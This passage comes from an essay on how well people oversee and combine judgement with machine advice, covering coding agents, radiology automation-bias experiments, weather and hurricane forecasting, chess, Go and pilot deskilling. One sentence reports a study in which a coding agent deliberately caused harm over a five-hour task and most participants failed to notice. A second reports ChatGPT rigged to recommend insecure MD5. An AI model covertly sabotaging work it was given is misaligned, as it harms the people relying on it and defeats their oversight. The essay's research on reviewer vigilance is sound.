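In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared human code with agent code, rather than tidy code with untidy code, and found a larger difference. They removed the contents of some functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. Agents then tried to make a further change to either the original human version or the rewritten one. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set, agents succeeded less often on the agent-written code, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about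 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

The usual measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better. Suppose the shop's original function reports an error when a customer doesn't exist, and an agent's version returns an empty record instead. Both might pass the existing tests, but a later change that relies on the error will work only with the original. The human code also had an advantage because people wrote the later tasks and their tests with that code in mind. The agents used mostly 2025 models, and newer ones may write code that is easier to build on.

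These two studies suggest that agents still benefit from good design, but not always for the reasons given in human style guides. Agents seem to need predictable functions more than short ones. Companies may start to judge code by how well agents can use it. Snorkel AI already lists a benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, that measures how well agents design code libraries for other agents. The best score is 48.9%, by Claude Opus 5.5. If companies judged code this way, the forecast part of taste would still matter, but an engineer's sense of what is readable would be a less reliable basis for the forecast.

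People may still want readable code for their own sake. If only agents can follow the payments code, the shop's approver has to rely on their summaries again. An agent could explain the code to her on request, but she couldn't check the explanation against code she can't read. How much readability the owners should require depends partly on how much control they want to keep. METR also warns that maintainers' standards for accepting code could change as agents write and review more of it.

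## Experiments on people deciding with machine advice

Letting a person overrule a machine improves the result only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 design decisions for the shop and gets 90 right. If the engineer corrects four of the ten mistakes but overrules six good decisions, the shop ends up with 88 good decisions, two fewer than it would have had without her. To find out how often this happens, researchers score the same task when done by people alone, by the machine alone, and by people who see the machine's answer.

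### Person and machine against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input.

People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points above people alone and about 2 points below the better of person and AI.

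The comparison with the better of the two is strict, because a company would have to know in advance which one that was. Picking the better one after seeing the scores also sets the baseline slightly too high, since luck affects the scores. But the figure of 0.64 is probably too high as well, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they found that AI helped people.

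The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team tested both situations with the same screens and pool of participants, and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

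Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the machine. A simpler explanation may be that people stay close to their own first answer, which loses little accuracy when they are the better judge and a lot when the machine is. Either way, the result is bad news for human reviewers, because improving models will overtake people at more tasks. The formula for combining forecasts showed that a weaker judge can still add something, so the loss probably comes more from how people use the advice than from a lack of useful knowledge.

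The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better (g = 0.19). Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the machine fills in routine material. An engineer who tells an agent how to arrange the shop's data does something similar, whereas an approver who accepts or rejects a finished design chooses from a fixed set.

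However, the advantage in creative tasks may have shrunk, because all these experiments date from before July 2023 and current models can supply many of the ideas themselves. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it reached its answer, made no significant difference to the results, so a longer explanation on the approver's one-page summary might not help her much either.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

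Some of the most detailed later experiments on how people use a machine's answer come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

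| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the image correctly, but still got more than half of these images wrong. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

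The table can't show how much harm the suggestions did, because nobody rated the images without them and the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, also warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, since the system was simulated. The radiologists' accuracy would depend heavily on how often the system was wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the 40 test images, the table implies that the very experienced radiologists would be right 71% of the time. If 5% are wrong, they would be right 80% of the time, unless they checked less carefully because errors were rare. Gommers, a researcher quoted by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), thinks the risk of wrong advice is relatively low in practice, because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do.

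*Automation bias in action*, a smaller study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, did include unaided readings. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms alone, then read them again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The second round came six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

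More surprisingly, on healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). Readers may have dismissed many of the marks but assumed that unmarked areas were safe, which would explain both changes. Similarly, an engineer who reads a pull request alongside an AI reviewer's comments might judge each comment sensibly but pay too little attention to the files that have none.

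In one experiment, an AI's false alarms seem not to have swayed very experienced people at all. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that experts can ignore false alarms.

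Even a large drop in accuracy after wrong advice doesn't prove that people trusted the machine too much. Someone who sensibly relies on a system that is right 95% of the time will also accept some of its wrong advice. To show overreliance, researchers have to work out how much weight the advice deserved.

### How radiologists combined the AI's view with their own

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each patient had a particular abnormality. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probability, the patient's clinical history, or both. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five specialists, because there is no definitive test for most of these abnormalities.

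The AI's answers were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing these answers moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make the estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. So the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's prediction.

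To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues had some of the radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI. The reading without it recorded what a radiologist already believed. The researchers then estimated how often the abnormality was present for each combination of a radiologist's belief and an AI prediction, which showed how far the prediction should have changed her mind. They compared this with how far she actually moved, using the following model:

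```
log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)
```

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Someone who combines the information correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. If she instead treats the AI as an independent second opinion, she counts all of its evidence, including whatever they both saw in the same X-ray.

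Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model with each kind of counting. The version that treats the AI's and the radiologist's opinions as independent matched the radiologists' behaviour much better, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they also counted shared evidence twice.

These two mistakes don't necessarily cancel out, because double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 60% probability, while the AI's estimate from the same shadow is 35%. Suppose also that 45% of past patients with this pair of estimates had the abnormality. She should lower her estimate to 45%. But if she treats the AI as independent, she takes its estimate as further evidence of disease, because 35% is higher than the 20% for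 a typical patient. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would raise her estimate to about 64%.

Double counting led the radiologists to adjust their answers in the wrong direction in an estimated 22.5% of readings, so the AI made those answers worse. In another 25.1%, they adjusted in the right direction without going too far, and the AI clearly improved their answers. Across all the readings, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

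*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) supports part of this account, since it also found that people gave AI advice too little weight. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Martin (2026) reanalysed the radiologists' data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. Neither years of experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain. An engineer's long record may therefore be a poor predictor of how well she will use a model's advice.

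### Why split the cases

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a patient didn't have the abnormality, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better alone. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they could see the prediction.

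The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis does. Agarwal and colleagues put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and calculated the best division for one abnormality, cloudy areas in the lungs. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without the AI.

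This recommendation is for people who are bad at combining advice with their own judgement. If radiologists could learn to do this correctly, most of the cases sent to them should come with the AI's prediction. The experiment also didn't test whether radiologists would behave differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI, which includes coding agents.

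A software team could copy the arrangement by letting agents settle routine choices and having an engineer think through the uncertain ones before reading their recommendations. But a coding agent may not flag a doubtful choice, whereas the chest X-ray system gave a probability for every case, so a hospital could see which cases were uncertain.

### Planted faults in agents' code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch this kind of mistake in small programs. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

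In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would reveal the fault even if rerunning the supplied example didn't.

The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The type of fault mattered more than programming level or experience with agents, since participants fixed 75% of the faults in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest one.

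Most people who missed a fault had checked the code in some way. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases the extra checking was too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases the participant produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. After missing a silent fault, participants rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

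Participants fixed 28% of faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but one participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The effect of seeing the agent fail may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, it is worrying for reviewers of good agents, because those agents will usually succeed many times between failures.

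In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 people worked with recent models on a coding task for about five hours, and 94% failed to notice that the agent was deliberately causing harm.

Greater trust in AI than in people doesn't seem to explain why programmers miss these faults. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 65% of reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 11% said they trusted them more. Experience made no significant difference. To test how such distrust affects behaviour, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), showed 32 software practitioners human-written code and labelled some of it as AI-generated. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers didn't score how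 many faults the practitioners found, so the extra time might still have helped.

Adding an AI reviewer may not solve the problem either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers read AI-written reviews of code. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Like the marks on the mammograms, the comments seem to have drawn attention to some parts of the code and away from others.

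Evidence from older coding assistants is mixed. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), one experiment with 47 people found that those with an assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but thought it was more secure. Another, with 58 people, found only marginal differences. In a third, researchers rigged ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated, insecure method of encoding data, and participants relied on ChatGPT too much despite warnings.

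### What a few hours can measure

All these researchers needed answers they could score, so the faults they planted in software were mostly bugs with a definite correction, such as a program ignoring refunds, which a test can detect. Nobody has planted a poor choice of database. The experiments therefore cover only short-term forecasts and plain errors, and provide very little evidence about preferences or about the forecasts that take longer to check, which make up much of taste in software architecture.

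The experimental conditions differ from ordinary work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Two-thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a fault, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a reliable agent. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

People's habits can also change over months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that it was usually right, or stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but nobody planted errors to see whether the radiologists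 would still catch them.

The experiments also measured automation bias rather than deskilling, since nobody is likely to lose a skill in a few hours. Taib and colleagues' readers found 71% of the cancers in question, then only 39% of them six weeks later with the AI. They presumably still had the skill, but didn't use it when the AI marked nothing.

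## Forecasters and chess players beside improving machines

Weather forecasting has a long enough record to show how a person's contribution changes as the machine improves, which experiments lasting a few hours can't do. Since 1966, the US National Weather Service has scored its local forecasters against the guidance they receive, which people wrote at first and computers have produced since the early 1970s. Chess and Go players have also worked beside programs that went from weak to unbeatable.

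### How forecasters edit and score a forecast

Weather models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, but their raw output may be consistently too warm or too wet at a particular place. A method called Model Output Statistics (MOS) compares a model's past output with the weather that stations later recorded, and uses the pattern to correct new forecasts. If the model has usually been 3°F too warm at an airport, MOS lowers the model's next forecast there. Forecasters start from this guidance and decide what to change.

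In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues describe how forecasters at one national centre worked in 2012. For temperatures several days ahead, a forecaster gave each model a weight, and software blended the models accordingly. The forecaster could then change the result at any of 448 places, and the software adjusted the surrounding map. For rain, forecasters drew lines of equal rainfall by hand.

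The scoring depends on the type of forecast. For temperature, it is the average size of the error in degrees. For the chance of rain, it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so lower is better. For heavy rain, Novak and colleagues use the threat score:

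```
threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)
```

If a forecaster predicts an inch of rain at ten places, and it falls at six of them and at two others, she scores 6 / (6 + 2 + 4), or 0.5.

### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, who ran scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the automated guidance, "put this into words, and go home" without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. Managers encouraged it, because they usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who did so and were right. Snellman also doubted that forecasters who normally accepted the guidance would do well in a crisis, and compared them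 to athletes who never practise but have to perform in the big game.

His evidence of decline was thin. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly worse over six years before improving again, and he admitted that he needed more information to be confident about the cause. Starting in December 1975, his region's headquarters tried to reverse the trend by sending every forecast office a weekly ranking of how far each had improved on the MOS rain forecasts. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been narrowing, but that winter it widened again, and they issued the best rain forecasts the region had ever given the public.

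One winter without a comparison group can't prove that the ranking caused the recovery. But if it did, the forecasters had probably stopped using their skill rather than lost much of it, because people are unlikely to relearn a lost skill in four months. An engineer who approves agents' designs might recover just as quickly if her manager started counting the bad designs she caught.

Snellman also found that the Weather Service's standard scoring method rated the airport forecasts from forecasters and MOS about equal, although forecasters were better at predicting very low cloud, which can stop aircraft from landing. They correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud came below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS.

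### Four decades of temperature and rain

Snellman put the forecasters' lead over guidance at roughly 10% in the 1970s. The *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary* for 1973 to 1978, by Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, found that the lead was already shrinking. A 20-year summary by the National Weather Service (1986) found that local forecasters were still usually ahead, but by less for forecasts further into the future.

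By 2004, whether forecasters beat the computer guidance depended on what they were forecasting. *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) compared the two for 80 places since 1966. Forecasters had kept a consistent lead on daily maximum temperatures. On minimum temperatures, their lead had almost disappeared in the warm half of the year and was shrinking in the cold half. On the chance of rain two days ahead, the guidance had beaten them in some recent seasons.

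These comparisons probably make the forecasters look better than they should, because Dallavalle and Dagostaro scored them against the Weather Service's "official" guidance, which wasn't always the newest or most accurate that forecasters could see. The guidance for temperatures 60 hours ahead improved sharply when a newer model became the official one in 2002.

*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, made a tougher comparison. It averaged the MOS forecasts from four models for 30 places in the second half of 2003. The forecasters' average temperature error was 2.35°F, which was better than the best single model's 2.56°F but slightly worse than the averaged forecast's 2.29°F. The averaged forecast also beat the forecasters on days when the temperature changed by at least 10°F, when many people expect human experience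 to matter most. Its error on those days was 3.48°F, against the forecasters' 3.64°F.

Novak and colleagues found the same pattern for heavy rain. Over two decades, the national centre's forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than the two main US models at predicting where an inch of rain would fall the next day. Their lead over the European model, which was better than the US ones, was 5% to 15%. The forecasters kept improving as the models did. One US model, at its rate of improvement, would have taken about 13 years to match the forecasters of 2012. An earlier study had estimated 14 years for those of 2001.

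But the forecasters did not beat an automated blend of many models that corrected for past errors. The two did about equally well on rain. A corrected average of many runs of the European model predicted maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead better than the forecasters did.

Their advantage also varied with the event. For extreme rainfall of three inches in a day, forecasters were well ahead of the individual models one day in advance but had little or no advantage three days in advance. When forecasters made small changes to one model's MOS guidance for temperature, they reduced the error by about 5%, while their rare changes of 8°F or more reduced it by nearly 15%. This doesn't contradict the 2003 result, because Baars and colleagues selected days when the temperature changed sharply and compared the forecasts with the average of four models, whereas Novak and colleagues selected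 occasions when a forecaster chose to make a large change and compared it with a single model.

By 2014, even a single well-corrected model could match the forecasters. In *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015) tested a MOS system, not yet in routine use, that was based on the European model. It was more accurate than the official forecasts for minimum temperatures and rain, and nearly as accurate for maximum temperatures.

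Much of what forecasters added seems to have come from knowing each model's usual errors and blending several models sensibly. Statisticians then automated both. An engineer who knows that coding agents tend to duplicate code has similar knowledge, and a lab could train the agents not to do this.

None of this shows whether Snellman's forecasters lost their skill. They saw the machine's guidance before making their forecasts, so their scores always include its help. Their lead would shrink if they were getting worse, but also if they stayed equally good while the guidance improved. Only a test without the guidance could distinguish the two.

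### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. In 2025 its forecasters began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average distance between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles, for that season:

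| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The official forecasts were very good by past standards and broke accuracy records in the eastern Pacific, but DeepMind's model was more accurate in most of these comparisons. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of those forecasts were for the same storms, so one unusual storm could change the figures a lot.

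The 2026 season made luck a less likely explanation. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, by early September, DeepMind's model was beating the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. In October, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. A forecaster who gave every model equal weight would have placed the landfall too far west.

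Forecasters could often see DeepMind's prediction before they issued their own, so the official forecast combined human judgement with the model's output. It still did worse than DeepMind's model alone, as combined judgements did in many of the short experiments on machine advice. In the forecasters' defence, they couldn't have known in advance which new model would be best in 2025.

Forecasters did better on wind speed. In 2025 they were about level with DeepMind's model in the Atlantic and ahead of it at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues also looked at rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts correctly predicted more of these events than the models did and had a higher threat score, although most of that period was before DeepMind's model was available.

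In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story, Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations, said specialists still decide which models best capture a particular storm and blend them. They also use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out the storm's current structure. Brown thinks this makes the specialist "more important than ever". The results for rapid intensification partly support him, but the track forecasts don't.

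Choosing and blending models can also be automated. The center's HCCA program already weights models by past performance and corrects their known errors. From 2023 to 2025, it predicted Atlantic tracks about as well as the official forecasts. The forecasters beat it slightly at most lead times in 2025, but they had access to DeepMind's model, which the center added to some of its blending programs only in 2026. In Lowry's figures for the 2025 season, HCCA was the best guide to wind speed.

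The official forecasts are also more consistent from one update to the next, which the error scores don't measure. Models can move a storm's predicted track back and forth every six or twelve hours, which makes it hard for officials to decide whether to evacuate a city. Forecasters shift the track gradually, and Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. During Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted track shifted back and forth much more than the official one. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

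Predicting a hurricane's path corresponds to the forecast part of taste, but deciding how much accuracy to give up for steadier forecasts belongs to the preference part. A program could easily smooth the forecasts once someone had made that decision.

### Human-computer chess

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he explained that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

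In 2005, a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of strong players with ordinary computers outperformed the best machines playing alone. But two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers, such as knowing which positions to examine more deeply and how to use the programs' output.

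This worked because the programs of the time had weaknesses that a person could learn. Some misjudged blocked positions, where nothing happens for many moves and a long-term plan matters more than calculation. A person who knew this could reject the move a program ranked first, or compare two programs and investigate the positions where they recommended different moves. The amateurs' useful skill was also a kind of forecasting, since they had to predict when a program would be wrong.

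The teams' advantage probably faded during the 2010s, as programs became much stronger and lost most of these weaknesses. The change is hard to date because nobody ran a long series of matches between teams and the same programs playing alone. A person who can't tell when the program is wrong can only leave its moves alone or replace good ones with worse ones, so the formula for combining forecasts would give that person's judgement zero weight.

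Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a continuing test. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use computers. The players still choose the openings and decide which lines their programs should study longest. But at the top level, the great majority of games are now draws because both sides have programs that rarely make a losing mistake.

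These draws are weaker evidence than they seem that the human adds little. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so a player who improved on the program's choices would often get the same half point as one who copied them. The score can no longer show whether the person is helping. Similarly, software tests cannot show which of two designs is better if both pass.

Chess also lacks most of what taste involves. The rules fix the aim, so a move's quality depends almost entirely on what it leads to. A player may prefer daring attacks to quiet positions, but gets no points for style.

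### Go players after AlphaGo

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Professionals kept competing at a game that machines now played better than they did. If superior machines always made people less skilled, the professionals' play should have become worse.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared, according to *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The study examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move, and compared that with the chance after the program's own choice. If the program's move would have given a player a 55% chance and her own gave her 52%, her move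 was three percentage points worse. After superhuman programs appeared, players also made more moves that nobody had tried in the same position before, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

The study compares different periods and has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training could have contributed to the improvement. Players who memorised a program's openings would also score better without necessarily understanding them, and a move that is new to human play can still be copied from a machine. But the size of the record and the timing of the change make it hard to argue that the programs harmed professional play overall.

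Go professionals differ from the forecasters in Snellman's warning because the machine never took over their work. They study with programs but choose every move themselves in tournament games. A program can also show them within seconds which move was a mistake, which is much faster feedback than an engineer gets about her choice of database. So the results are good evidence that people can improve their forecasts by learning from a better machine if they keep doing the whole task, but they provide little evidence about people who only approve what the machine does.

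In Go, too, a person can become more skilled while becoming less useful to the machine. Professionals play better than they did in 2015, but their advice would not improve a top program's play. Practice might similarly keep an engineer's judgement sharp even if that judgement has no effect on the design.

### Where software has no agreed score

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and the hurricane center issued 240 official forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. A software company makes big architectural choices too rarely to build a comparable record of whether its engineer or a model is the better judge.

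Storm forecasts can also be compared fairly, because a forecast doesn't change where the storm goes, and the error in each predicted path can be measured as a distance. A software team never sees how a design it rejected would have turned out. It can count the hours and faults that follow from the design it chose, but those numbers also depend on how many customers arrive and which features the owners ask for.

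Even an agreed score covers only what people chose to measure, as Snellman found with low cloud. A software company could score designs by the cost of later changes and still not measure whether its staff can understand the payments code, which is partly a matter of preference.

The lack of a score creates a different problem for the part of taste that involves forecasting. Meteorologists could see from their scores each season that the guidance was catching up with them. If a model became better than the shop's engineer at predicting which designs would be hard to change, she might keep overruling it for years without anyone noticing the mistake. Her company could just as easily stop consulting her while she was still the better judge.

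## Tests of pilots and doctors with the automation taken away

The weather forecasters always had computer guidance when they were scored. Researchers have tested two other groups without automated help: airline pilots in flight simulators, and doctors who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. These tests are the most direct evidence on deskilling, but their results differ on how much of it happens.

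### Sixteen pilots without their flight computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots all flew the 747-400 for US airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

On a 747-400, the autopilot can move the controls, and the flight director shows a pilot who is flying by hand which way to steer. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and turns the aircraft towards each new point on the route. Another system warns the crew when an instrument fails.

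To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route on autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand with only the basic instruments. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or drifted far enough off course for the needle on the course indicator to reach the end of its scale.

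The researchers used a different test for the mental side of flying, in which they took away the flight computer. The pilots had to navigate with a printed chart and radio beacons, and set up the equipment again for each leg. The researchers also turned off the failure warnings without telling the pilots and introduced three faults. One made the pilot's altimeter lag, one skewed the heading indicator, and one made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. A second pilot carried out orders but gave no advice.

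Casner and colleagues found hand control mostly intact, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None of them practised navigating by beacons alone, and they had more trouble with that:

| Task without the flight computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
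| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were, or decide what had to happen next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

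The pilots nearly always noticed when an instrument behaved oddly, but often didn't follow this up. When the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 never compared it with the working altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Only nine pilots correctly diagnosed the heading fault. In the airspeed failure, all but one trusted the false reading until they heard the stall warning, which signals that the aircraft is close to losing lift. Half of the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the others set it off between four and 13 times.

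About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when they had the flight computer and 5% when they didn't. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep practising the mental skills if they follow the flight closely while the computer runs it, and lose them if they let their minds drift.

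If that is right, supervising a machine could maintain some of a person's judgement. The shop's engineer might stay in practice by working out each design alongside the agent instead of waiting for its summary. But the researchers measured attention and errors in the same simulator session, so some pilots may have been bored or tired that day, and others may always have been less attentive and less skilled. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

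### Whether thinking fades faster than hand control

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they used the pilots' training and current performance to infer which skills had declined. The hand-flying and navigation tests may also have differed in difficulty. The published results add up to 53 missed assignments out of 672 (8%) when the pilots flew by hand, and errors on 27 of 160 tasks (17%) when they navigated without the computer. The difference is clear, but some of the hand flying was also poor. In one of the two hand-flown settings, the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments while abandoning a landing.

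The navigation errors were more serious, though. Pilots who missed an altitude while flying the programmed route by hand were off by less than 1,000 feet on average. Those who missed one without the computer were off by an average of almost 4,700 feet, because they hadn't started the descent.

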